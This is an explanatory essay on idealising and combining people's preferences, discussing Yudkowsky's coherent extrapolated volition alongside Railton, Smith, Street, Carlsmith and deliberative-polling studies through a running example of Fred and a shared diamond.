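# Combining people's idealised preferences when those preferences conflict

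## What does it mean to idealise preferences and then combine them?

An idealised preference is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as more knowledge, more reflection or better self-control. Some ethical theories use idealised preferences to define what is good for a person, and some proposals for very powerful AI systems use them to decide what the system should do. Extrapolation means working out these preferences from the person as they are now. It gives a separate result for each person, so a group that must act as one also needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. The two steps raise different problems, and a person can lose out in either.

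### Fred and the boxes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces idealisation with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A would not help him, even though he asked for it. He gives several reasons. Box A would disappoint Fred, and box B would make him happier. Fred would predictably wish later that he had picked B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which box that was. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this improved sense his volition, as opposed to his decision. Fred's case feels easy because all these reasons favour box B, but they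 can conflict in other cases. For example, a man might be happier with a comforting falsehood that he would reject if he knew it was false.

Extrapolation can supply more than missing facts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in an online reference work, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-insight, with some extra self-control. Yudkowsky illustrates the third with another story about Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve and has made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred in him. The decision conflicts with his own view of the kind of person he ought to be, and Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's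 volition does not include killing Steve.

The further an extrapolation goes, the harder it is to explain the result to the person as they are today. Yudkowsky calls this difficulty distance. At short distance, as with box B, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the answer. At medium distance, as with sparing Steve, he would need a long education before the answer looked obvious. At long distance, he would find the answer incomprehensible rather than annoying.

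Yudkowsky would normally let people make only short extrapolations of each other's preferences. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and far too fond of meddling. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a very powerful AI. He thinks that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway would be hardly better than shooting him.

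### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Philosophers idealised people's preferences long before anyone thought of doing it by machine. The idea is attractive because present wishes often rest on error, and such wishes are a poor guide even to what is good for the person who has them.

Ideal observer theories apply idealisation to moral judgment. They hold that the attitudes of a hypothetical ideal observer determine whether a moral judgment is true (Kawall 2013, *Ideal Observer Theories*). Philosophers define this observer as free of the usual causes of bad judgment: false beliefs, missing information, bias in one's own favour and inconsistency. Some readers count Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, but Kawall names Roderick Firth's 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" as perhaps the best-known explicit defence. Richard Brandt took up the approach in his early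 work.

A single ideal observer impartially weighs different people's interests against each other. Ideal advisor theories instead give each person their own advisor, an improved version of that person, so they leave this weighing undone. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) classes Brandt's later work as an ideal advisor theory, along with Yudkowsky's proposal and the work of Peter Railton and David Lewis.

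The most useful version to know in detail is in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his body, mind, history and circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's situation. Asking what A+ wants for himself would be a mistake, because A+ has no use for more information and A may badly need some. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus can see this, and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and surroundings, and that the imaginary advisor only responds to those facts.

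Lewis's account is more schematic. He developed it in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), and his contribution was reprinted under the same title (Lewis 2009). He defines a value as something of the appropriate kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and lists the questions this raises, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. For Michael Smith (2009), to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it if one were in a state beyond all rational criticism.

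Idealising preferences doesn't guarantee pleasant results. Railton admits that some people may need unappetising things in order to flourish, and he prefers to call such things morally bad while still counting them as good for the person. Zhuang (2025) raises a more basic worry about things that are good for someone in themselves, arguing that Railton's analysis either struggles to explain why the person should care about them or is circular. If "better conditions" means only more facts and more computing power, Fred may ask why he should care what someone in those conditions would want for him. If it means whatever conditions make someone a good judge of Fred's good, the definition uses the thing it set out to define. The worry matters little in the diamond case, since Fred already wants the diamond, but it becomes more serious as his idealised preferences move further from his actual ones.

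### Combining the results

Railton does not expect everyone's improved self to want the same things, because people and their circumstances differ. So he needs a rule for combining what they want. His rule is that the right act is the one that would be rational from a social point of view, with the interests of everyone affected counted equally under full information.

What a rule can do depends on the kind of preferences it combines. Ordinal preferences only rank the options, while cardinal preferences also record how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Suppose, extending Yudkowsky's story, that Fred owns the diamond jointly with two neighbours, Gita and Hal, and they must decide whether to put it in a shrine, trade it for medicine or trade it for a boat. All three know the facts and have thought hard about them. Their cardinal preferences are as follows.

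| | Shrine | Medicine | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gita | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Hal | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 13 | 0 |

The winner depends on how we combine these people's considered wishes. A majority vote uses only the rankings, and medicine beats the shrine by two to one. If we add up the numbers instead, the shrine wins by 18 to 13.

However, the totals depend on the scale used for each person. Fred's row shows that, for him, the gap between shrine and medicine is nine times the gap between medicine and boat. Dividing his whole row by ten preserves this information, but the totals become 9 for the shrine and 12.1 for medicine, so medicine now wins. Adding therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another, and that needs a common scale.

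Railton says in a footnote that his theory needs a rather strong thesis of interpersonal comparison. He proposes to make the comparison by asking whether satisfying one interest would matter more to me if I were A than satisfying another would if I were B. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and stable answers. That is a lot to assume, and he offers little support for it beyond remarking that people make a weaker comparison of the same sort when they choose between actions that would change their own future desires.

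Any rule also needs an extrapolation base, which is the set of beings whose preferences the procedure extrapolates and counts. Lewis's question about who "we" are is one form of the problem of choosing this base, and Muehlhauser and Helm list "Whose values should be extrapolated?" among the open questions for any such proposal.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had matured further in each other's company. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people alive at the time, act where the extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and hold back where they do not. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point that could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else, and Arbital describes it as a goal for a later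 system and much too hard for a first attempt. Idealising and combining are hard to separate in CEV because Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate each person in isolation. People mature together, and so influence one another's values before any aggregation rule is applied. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour extrapolation in general, think the part about maturing together is especially vulnerable.

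### Three ways to be overridden

A person is overridden when the procedure's result sets aside their actual or idealised preference. This can happen by correction, defeat or exclusion, and Fred can be overridden in all three ways.

The box example is a case of correction. Fred asks for box A and gets box B because his own idealised wish overrides his actual one, and nobody else's preferences are involved. He will probably approve once he opens the box. Railton offers a reason why people tend to accept correction. Someone who wonders whether a thing is really good for him, and then learns that with full information he would want himself not to want it, will normally see that as a reason not to pursue it, even if he still craves it. If Fred still objects, he can say that the extrapolation was wrong about him, or that nobody had the right to act on it over his protest. Both complaints become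 stronger the further the extrapolation goes beyond what he now understands, because he can check that the diamond was in box B but not a conclusion he cannot understand.

Fred loses later, when the three neighbours vote. He knows all the facts and still wants the shrine, but Gita and Hal want medicine and outvote him. More information will not reconcile him to the result, because his wish does not rest on a mistake. Yudkowsky writes that his own extrapolated volition might also disagree with humanity's, and that he would then have no obligation to change his mind, because a CEV has no moral authority. He also concedes that a majority's extrapolated wishes could override what a minority regards as an inalienable right. Who loses depends on the rule for combining preferences. If the neighbours instead add up the numbers in the table as they stand, Fred gets his shrine and Gita and Hal lose.

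As an example of exclusion, suppose Gita and Hal decide that only people on their side of the island have a say, and Fred lives on the other side. Fred cannot complain that the rule gave his wish too little weight, because his wish was never an input. The choice of medicine is now unanimous. A narrow base can produce agreement by leaving out the people who would have disagreed, so we can infer little about fairness from unanimity until we know who was left out.

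A person can be overruled both by his better-informed self and by his neighbours. Fred might ask for the boat because he wrongly believes the bay is full of fish. Fully informed, he would want the shrine, but the vote gives him medicine. Gita and Hal could easily mislead him by describing the whole outcome as correction and saying that he would really want medicine if he understood. He would still want the shrine, and their description would hide from him that he was outvoted. Yudkowsky describes a similar abuse when he warns against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests.

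### Being counted and being protected

Exclusion need not leave a person worst off, even though it sounds like the worst of these. A person is counted if their values are an input to the decision, and protected if the result respects their welfare or rights, whether or not their values were an input. Gita and Hal could exclude Fred from the vote and still bring him a full share of the medicine, or they could count his vote, outvote him, and bring him nothing.

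Arbital defends limiting the base to living humans on the grounds that leaving a being's volition out of the extrapolation is not the same as not caring about that being. The result could still protect animals, for example, if even a small part of humanity strongly opposed hurting them and the rest had little to gain from hurting them. The weakness is that this protection lasts only as long as somebody inside the base wants it enough.

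Counting a person's preferences can also fail to protect that person. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old, whose mind contains no plan to become an adult; that idea comes from genes and parents. A procedure that extrapolated each infant strictly from its own present mind might produce something other than a human adult, even if it gave the infant's wishes full consideration. Yudkowsky regards this as following philosophy off a cliff, though he grants that a later civilisation might see it differently.

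Someone has moral standing if they matter morally for their own sake, so that they can be wronged. If Fred has moral standing, his neighbours wrong him when they let him go without medicine for no good reason. They may also wrong him if they give him all the medicine he needs but no vote. That depends on whether moral standing includes a claim to be counted or only a claim to be protected.

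## Would people's values still conflict after full reflection?

Fred lost the vote on the diamond because he and his neighbours still wanted different things after they had all learned the facts and thought hard about them. If everyone's idealised preferences were the same, which philosophers call convergence, nobody would lose in that way, and a group's choice of aggregation rule would hardly matter.

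The strongest claim about convergence is that every fully rational being, human or not, would end up with the same values. A weaker claim is that nearly all humans would, because they have similar brains and upbringings. The weakest is that reflection would reduce disagreement. These claims are easily confused. Evidence that reflection reduces disagreement doesn't show that it ends disagreement, and an imaginary rational being with bizarre values refutes the strongest claim but is little evidence about humans.

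### Disagreements that rest on mistakes

A lot of ordinary disagreement looks removable. Yudkowsky lists several sources of it that extrapolation should weaken: people guess differently about simple facts, reason badly, have impulses that would count for less if they were more like the people they wish they were, and make some decisions that they would not want an extrapolation to include. Suppose Hal wants to trade the diamond for a boat because he wrongly thinks the bay is full of fish, and Fred opposes the medicine because he holds a grudge against the doctor, which he is ashamed of. If Hal learned the truth about the bay and Fred lost his grudge, both might join Gita in wanting medicine.

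Mistakes can hide conflict as well as cause it. Suppose Gita and Hal both want the medicine because each believes it will cure their own sick child. If they then learn there is only one dose, their agreement ends, because it depended on a mistake. Becoming a better person can have the same effect. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating Fred's wish to improve himself may make his eventual wishes harder to predict, because hundreds of his other decisions may depend on what kind of person he decides to be.

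The list gives good reason to think that reflection would remove some disagreements. But people would disagree less overall only if reflection removed more conflicts than it uncovered. That seems likely to me for disputes about how to reach a shared goal, and much less clear for disputes about who gets what.

### Do hatreds cancel out?

Yudkowsky has another argument, which does not depend on anyone having made a mistake. He writes that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone. He argues that when these wishes are combined, the hatreds cancel out, while Gandhi's and King's wishes reinforce each other.

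To see when this works, imagine an island of 100 people in two groups, A and B. Each partisan gives a weight of +1 to the good of every member of their own group, including themselves, and −1 to the good of every member of the other group. The table shows the total weight that the islanders give to one person's good.

| | A member of A | A member of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in A and 50 in B, all partisans | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
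| 80 in A and 20 in B, all partisans | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 80 = −60 |
| 80 in A and 20 in B, half of each group loving everyone | 50 + 40 − 10 = 80 | 50 + 10 − 40 = 20 |

The hatreds cancel when the groups are the same size, but only because each group's affection for its own members offsets the other group's hatred. When the groups are unequal, some hatred of the minority remains in the total. The result is even worse when everyone shares an enemy. If all 100 islanders hate one outcast, their wishes add up just as Gandhi's and King's do. But goodwill has an advantage. In the 80–20 case, the total for a member of B becomes positive once more than three-eighths of each group love everyone.

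Yudkowsky doesn't propose to add up wishes this simply, and the sums assume that everyone's feelings can be measured on a common scale. The larger problem is that his argument is about the total, and the partisans on the island still hate each other after their wishes are added up. Even where the argument works, it is a reason to expect a kind result from combining people's values, but not to expect the values themselves to converge.

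People who love everyone can also disagree about what is good for everyone. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a very powerful AI and are cautious enough to fear their own errors. He thinks they would advise him to extrapolate the whole world's wishes quite far, because they expect everyone to accept Islam in the end. He would accept much the same procedure, but he doesn't share that expectation. People can agree on how to reflect while holding incompatible beliefs about where reflection leads, so some of them will be disappointed by the result.

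### Smith on what rational people would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that when we say someone has a reason to act in certain circumstances, we mean that all fully rational agents would want that person to act that way in those circumstances. He starts from the way people talk about reasons. When Gita says that there is a reason to buy the medicine and Fred denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if "a reason" meant only something that the speaker's own idealised self would want, both of them could be right. On Smith's account, a fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes working their desires into a coherent and unified whole.

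On this view, when we talk about reasons, we assume that rational agents would converge. That assumption might be wrong, and Smith accepts that if they would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about. He is hopeful because moral disputes that once looked hopeless, such as the one over slavery, gave way to wide agreement, partly through argument. Where disagreement persists, he thinks we can often explain it by something other than free reflection, such as deference to a religious authority.

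The historical record is real evidence, but mere drift in values can also explain much of it. Societies that trade with each other, read the same books and copy each other's laws will tend to develop similar moral views, whether or not reason requires those views. Later generations will also tend to see the change as progress, because they hold the views it produced. Yudkowsky, who believes that moral ideas have improved greatly, imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

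People who agreed completely about reasons might still conflict. Suppose Gita and Hal each have a sick child, and there is only one dose of medicine. They could agree that any parent with a sick child has a reason to try to get medicine for that child, and still want incompatible things. Smith could answer that fully rational people would also agree about who should get the dose once they had considered both claims. That would resolve the conflict, but it requires people to agree on how to divide things fairly, which is one of the subjects they disagree about most.

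### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street denies that rationality guarantees any of this. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses characters that philosophers invented to challenge views like hers. Allan Gibbard's Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. Derek Parfit's man with future Tuesday indifference cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday.

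Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. They know all the facts, reason perfectly and have values that fit together. She holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own evaluative standpoint, so an eccentric with coherent values is making no mistake. Most readers find this hard to accept. Street thinks this is because they imagine the eccentrics as ordinary humans with one peculiar habit. If we fill in the details properly, we get someone very strange, and it becomes easier to believe that such a being would have strange reasons.

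The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier selves would then effectively be at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make it suffer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on a philosophy blog, agrees that such changes complicate the case and proposes a different interpretation. Someone whose wishes reverse every week is a poor example of how odd values can remain even when a person's preferences are fully consistent. Caligula is a better example because his horrible desires can stay the same over time.

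A single coherent Caligula would refute Smith. Smith's best reply is that Caligula must fail some test of rationality other than consistency, but he then has to describe that test without making decency part of it.

The more modest claim that human beings would converge can survive Street's argument. Her eccentrics show at most that coherent people with terrible values are possible, while a proposal like CEV depends on what actual people would want. If real Caligulas are rare, or would change their minds on reflection, humans might still converge because of their biology and upbringing. This convergence would be a lucky fact about one species, and someone with different values could not be called irrational merely for not sharing it.

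### When people agree about the facts

Real disagreements would be better evidence about humans than invented ones. Richard Brandt looked for them in the 1940s among the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, and reported one in *Ethical Theory* (1959). Hopi children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. The adults Brandt spoke to didn't object, although they believed that the birds felt pain. Brandt looked for a difference in factual belief that would explain why he and they disagreed, such as a belief that the animals would be rewarded in an afterlife. He found none and concluded that he and the Hopi probably differed in their basic attitudes.

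Critics such as Michele Moody-Adams reply that an outsider can easily miss a background belief or misunderstand what a practice means to its participants. Brandt's case also falls well short of full reflection. His informants knew that the birds suffered, but someone who knows this might still feel differently after vividly imagining the birds' pain. Still, the case casts doubt on the hope that moral disagreement will disappear once people agree on the facts.

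Professional philosophers have not reached agreement either. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher Anthony Beavers as saying that more than two thousand years of moral inquiry have brought no consensus on how to tell right from wrong. Philosophers get credit for original positions, so their profession may preserve disagreements that other people would drop. Two thousand years of argument among people who each had only one lifetime to think is also much less than full reflection. Still, anyone who expects values to converge needs to explain why convergence has been so slow.

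One possible reason people's values might still conflict after full reflection is that experience corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad values. Joe Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. A fisherman who is wrong about the bay comes home with empty nets, but a person with coherent but terrible values may predict everything correctly and so get no such correction. Yudkowsky was explaining why an AI system might behave well in familiar situations and still end up with alien goals. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to people. Human minds are also full of loosely connected impulses, and the values someone reaches by resolving the contradictions may depend on small details of how they do it.

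Carlsmith therefore calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", but he does not claim to have refuted it. He thinks many people would make a good future if they had the power to shape it, and he considers several assumptions behind his own worry open to question.

### Familiar cases and extreme ones

Present agreement may also be a poor guide to what people would want after fully working out their values. Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who thinks morality consists of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. As long as the train stays in the centre, nobody needs to know which line they are on. Further out, the lines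 separate and end on opposite sides of the region.

People who seem almost identical in outlook can diverge in this way. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Carlsmith notes that they may think in the same way and even write for the same blogs. Both will support a hospital, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. In *Which Consequentialism?* (2009), Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton similarly describe many "free variables" in theories that judge acts by their results. Two people can agree that we should bring about the best outcome and still disagree about what makes an outcome good, whose good counts, and how to add it up.

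This argument is strongest when someone intends to pursue a set of values to its limit. It may matter little for Fred's island, where none of the options is extreme. If people used great power mainly to prevent famine and disease, their values might never lead them to disagree. The argument therefore shows that agreement could break down, but how often that would happen depends on how people use their power.

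Partiality causes conflict even when nobody's values are extreme. Many people care most about themselves, then about their families and communities. In Carlsmith's example, Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Their values have the same form, so even unlimited argument might not reveal a mistake in either, yet they compete for the same goods. Reflection might make both of them more impartial. Or their selfish wants might be easy to satisfy, so that in a rich enough world only their impartial wishes would determine what else happens. Carlsmith treats both possibilities as further hypotheses that need evidence.

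### Path dependence

There may be several answers to what Fred would want after reflection, although for convenience we have so far written as if there were one. Reflection is path-dependent if its outcome depends on how it proceeds, for example on the order in which someone hears the arguments.

The values a person reaches through reflection may depend on the order in which they hear arguments, even when the arguments and facts are the same. Suppose a priest tells Fred that people who attack a tradition usually haven't understood what it does for those who live by it, and a doctor tells him that people invent clever reasons to defend whatever they grew up with. If Fred hears the priest first, he may decide that the doctor hasn't understood the tradition, and go on wanting the shrine. If he hears the doctor first, he may decide that the priest is inventing clever reasons, and come to want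 medicine. Each version of Fred can explain where the other went wrong, so asking them whether they are happy with their reflection won't tell us which to trust.

Let *p* be the effect of the priest's argument on a person's values, *d* the effect of the doctor's, and *v* Fred's starting values. Path dependence means that *d*(*p*(*v*)), where Fred hears the priest first, can differ from *p*(*d*(*v*)), where he hears the doctor first. If Fred has two possible endpoints, then it can't be true that everyone reaches the same values by every route. But even if Fred and Gita each reached a single endpoint by every route, their endpoints could still differ from each other.

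The choice of idealising conditions raises the same problem. An advisor who reflects calmly may favour saving the greatest number of people, while one who vividly imagines each person's situation may think a parent should save their own child. Both calmness and vivid imagination sound like improvements, and we will not settle how much of each to include by learning more facts.

Fred may not be able to choose well how he should be idealised, because today he may have no settled view, or a foolish one. Asking a wiser Fred instead requires us to know already what would make him wiser. Yudkowsky recognises this circularity and proposes starting from Fred's present judgment of wisdom, asking what a Fred improved by that standard would count as wisdom, and repeating the process while tracking how far it has moved from the present Fred. The result still depends on the starting point, and a prejudice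 that shapes the first step could also shape every later one.

Averaging over many possible routes of reflection avoids favouring one of them, but it may produce a view that no version of Fred holds. If half the routes lead to the shrine and half to medicine, the average is an even split, even though every fully reflective Fred firmly prefers one or the other.

Yudkowsky writes that copies of Fred whose lives diverged by chance would probably design different AIs, and that different definitions of volition might settle at different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He doesn't much mind, provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. That attitude is reasonable if everyone would find each endpoint pleasant, but it is harder to share for someone who would keep their temple at one endpoint and lose it at another.

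How far apart the endpoints of reflection lie is an empirical question. The two Freds disagree about the shrine, but perhaps no plausible Fred would throw the medicine into the sea or want his neighbours' children to die. A person's possible reflective selves could all reject most options without ever agreeing on the best one, and the same could be true of humanity.

### What happens when people deliberate

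Nobody can observe full reflection, but researchers have studied what happens when ordinary people receive information and time to talk. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and retake the survey.

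*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Texas in September 2019 discussing five major issues. A control group answered the same questions without taking part. The participants moved closer together on many of the most polarised proposals and felt more warmly towards the opposing party. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to enter legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%.

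These are large changes for a few days of talk. They still leave plenty of disagreement, since a party is divided when 40% of its members support a proposal. The questions were also about policies, and a voter who learns what a programme costs may turn against it without changing any deeper value.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean, 2013) examines whether deliberation makes disagreement more orderly by bringing preferences closer to being single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options along one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Without this structure, majority votes on three or more options can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a problem related to Arrow's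 theorem on the limits of voting rules.

Fred and his neighbours can show the difference. Suppose they begin with these rankings.

| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Fred | shrine, medicine, boat | shrine, medicine, boat |
| Gita | medicine, boat, shrine | medicine, boat, shrine |
| Hal | boat, shrine, medicine | boat, medicine, shrine |

Before they talk, one majority prefers the shrine to medicine, another prefers medicine to the boat, and a third prefers the boat to the shrine. As they talk, they become convinced that the choice is really between spiritual and practical benefits, with medicine somewhere in the middle. Hal swaps his second and third choices, and everyone's ranking now fits a line from shrine to medicine to boat. Medicine now beats each of the other options by two votes to one, although all three people still have different favourites.

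List and colleagues compared preferences before and after several deliberative polls. They measured each group's closeness to single-peakedness as the largest share of its members whose rankings fitted one shared ordering of the options along a line. That share tended to rise, and it rose more on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Substantive agreement did not generally increase. Deliberation can therefore help a group reach a stable decision while its members still want different things, so a stable decision is not by itself evidence that their values have converged.

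More recently, Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested an AI mediator built on language models in experiments with 5,734 participants in total. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system produced a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their positions also tended to move closer together. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly recruited to be representative of the UK population.

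The 56% figure compares one mediator with another, so it doesn't measure how far anyone's values changed. People can endorse a carefully worded joint statement and still want different things. The researchers also trained the system to find statements that groups would accept, and the system did not check whether participants' opinions rested on true beliefs. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people can find words they all accept than of whether better-informed people would want the same things.

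We can learn little about full reflection from even the best of these experiments. Suppose two groups start 60 percentage points apart and end a weekend 50 points apart. If each further weekend closed another sixth of the gap, it would eventually almost vanish. But the gap could equally shrink to 48 points and stay there, and the first weekend's result is consistent with both outcomes.

The participants also read the same briefing, hear the same experts and talk to each other, so some of their agreement may come from this shared process. A better test would give similar groups the same material in different orders, keep the groups apart, and check whether they reached the same views. Small samples can also miss people with rare values. If one person in 10,000 were a coherent Caligula, a world of eight billion would contain 800,000 of them, but a random sample of 500 would have about a 95%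 chance of containing none.

### How much agreement would be enough?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers what convergence would have to achieve for the long-term future to go nearly as well as possible. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best, but that alone need not make such a future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, people might achieve a near-best future if they converged on the right values and deliberately aimed for the best one.

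MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there will be widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which future decision-makers avoid every major moral mistake and are both willing and able to act on what they conclude. If there is a correct moral view, it may be too alien to motivate people. If there isn't one, people who start with different views are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific values. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about partial convergence combined with trade between groups that still disagree, though they warn that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains.

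Their standard is so demanding that people could fall far short of it and still agree that nobody should starve. Yudkowsky relies on this more limited agreement when he describes CEV as emergency first aid, and he guesses that people's extrapolated wishes are more likely to agree where the need is more obvious. He also accepts that the attempt might fail, and that humanity might not want anything coherent.

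He also raises a worse possibility, in which reflection leaves 80% of humanity in one group and 20% in another, each with a coherent set of wishes. The smaller group might care about fairness while the larger one cared only about itself. More reflection would not help the smaller group if the larger one had already thought everything through and still didn't care.

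## What does coherent extrapolated volition do when people's wishes conflict?

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV includes rules for weighing conflicting wishes. A few pages later, he decides that these rules don't belong in the system's initial design and treats them as possible later additions. The change matters most to a minority whose wishes still differ from everyone else's after full reflection.

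### How much a wish counts

Under the original rules, spread, muddle and distance can all reduce the weight given to a wish that someone would have on reflection. Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and expects to replace them with something better.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. Suppose the AI predicts that Fred would want the shrine in 70% of the ways his reflection might go and the medicine in the other 30%. More computing power may not narrow this down, because the outcome may depend on chance. Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wishes are muddled if, given either the shrine or the medicine, he would complain about not having the other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today.

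Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle in those wishes and no strong disagreement against them. It increases as more people actively agree, and as stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy support their wishes. It decreases as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition reduces it less. Coherence is therefore not decided by majority vote, and Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

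Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing conflicting wishes. A simple formula would multiply the percentage of people on each side by the strength of their wish, from 0 to 10, and by its clarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose 60% of the islanders would quite like to move an old temple, 10% would hate it, and the rest don't care.

| | Percentage | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the temple | 60 | 2 | 0.5 | 60 |
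| Leave it alone | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 |

The minority can stop the move. But if the majority's clarity were 0.8 instead of 0.5, its weight would be 96 and the move would go ahead. Someone has to choose these scales before the system runs, including one for comparing the strength of different people's wishes.

The rule also favours single-minded people. Someone who sees the point of both sides tends to have a weaker and more muddled wish than a zealot with a settled philosophy. Extrapolation should remove some of this advantage by correcting certainty that rests on ignorance, but a zealot who is still certain after full reflection would keep the advantage.

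### Preventing is easier than steering

Yudkowsky calls whatever the AI does to serve coherent wishes "influence". He wants influence that prevents something to require less agreement than influence that steers humanity towards a particular future. The agreement required increases as influence rules out a wider range of futures or steers towards a narrower one. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't do that".

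He gives the example of an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

This asymmetry protects people who want to be left alone. If 80% of the islanders want everyone to live in one town and 20% want to stay on their farms, the majority is asking for a narrow, specific future, while the farmers only have to block it.

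The rule gives less guidance when both sides are trying to prevent something. Suppose some islanders want to cut down a forest that others hold sacred. The worshippers want the AI to prevent the felling, and the loggers want to prevent the AI from interfering. The rule seems to favour the worshippers, because they want to rule out only one narrow outcome, the loss of the forest. But the loggers' opposition reduces the coherence of the wish to save the forest, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to weigh one veto against another.

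### What happens without agreement

Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

This protects people against bad guesses, but not against a majority whose wishes the AI has predicted correctly. Yudkowsky imagines an extrapolation that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree with some proposition. There would be little uncertainty about humanity's overall view, but roughly a fifth of people would still disagree.

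He also rejects forcing people's wishes to cohere, but he would let the AI do a small search, varying how far it extrapolates and trying one alternative order for the steps. The AI would look only for coherence, accept the first adequate result, and give up if nothing worked. Even this small search could affect who loses. If people agree at one distance of extrapolation but not at another, the AI will settle on the distance where they agree, which disadvantages anyone who would have had more allies at a different one.

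The later Arbital article gives a simpler rule, that the AI should leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes about it don't agree. Nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, but people may never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the disaster and let people choose their own toppings. If the extrapolation found no agreement on anything, even on preventing the disaster, the designers should suspect that they had defined people's wishes badly.

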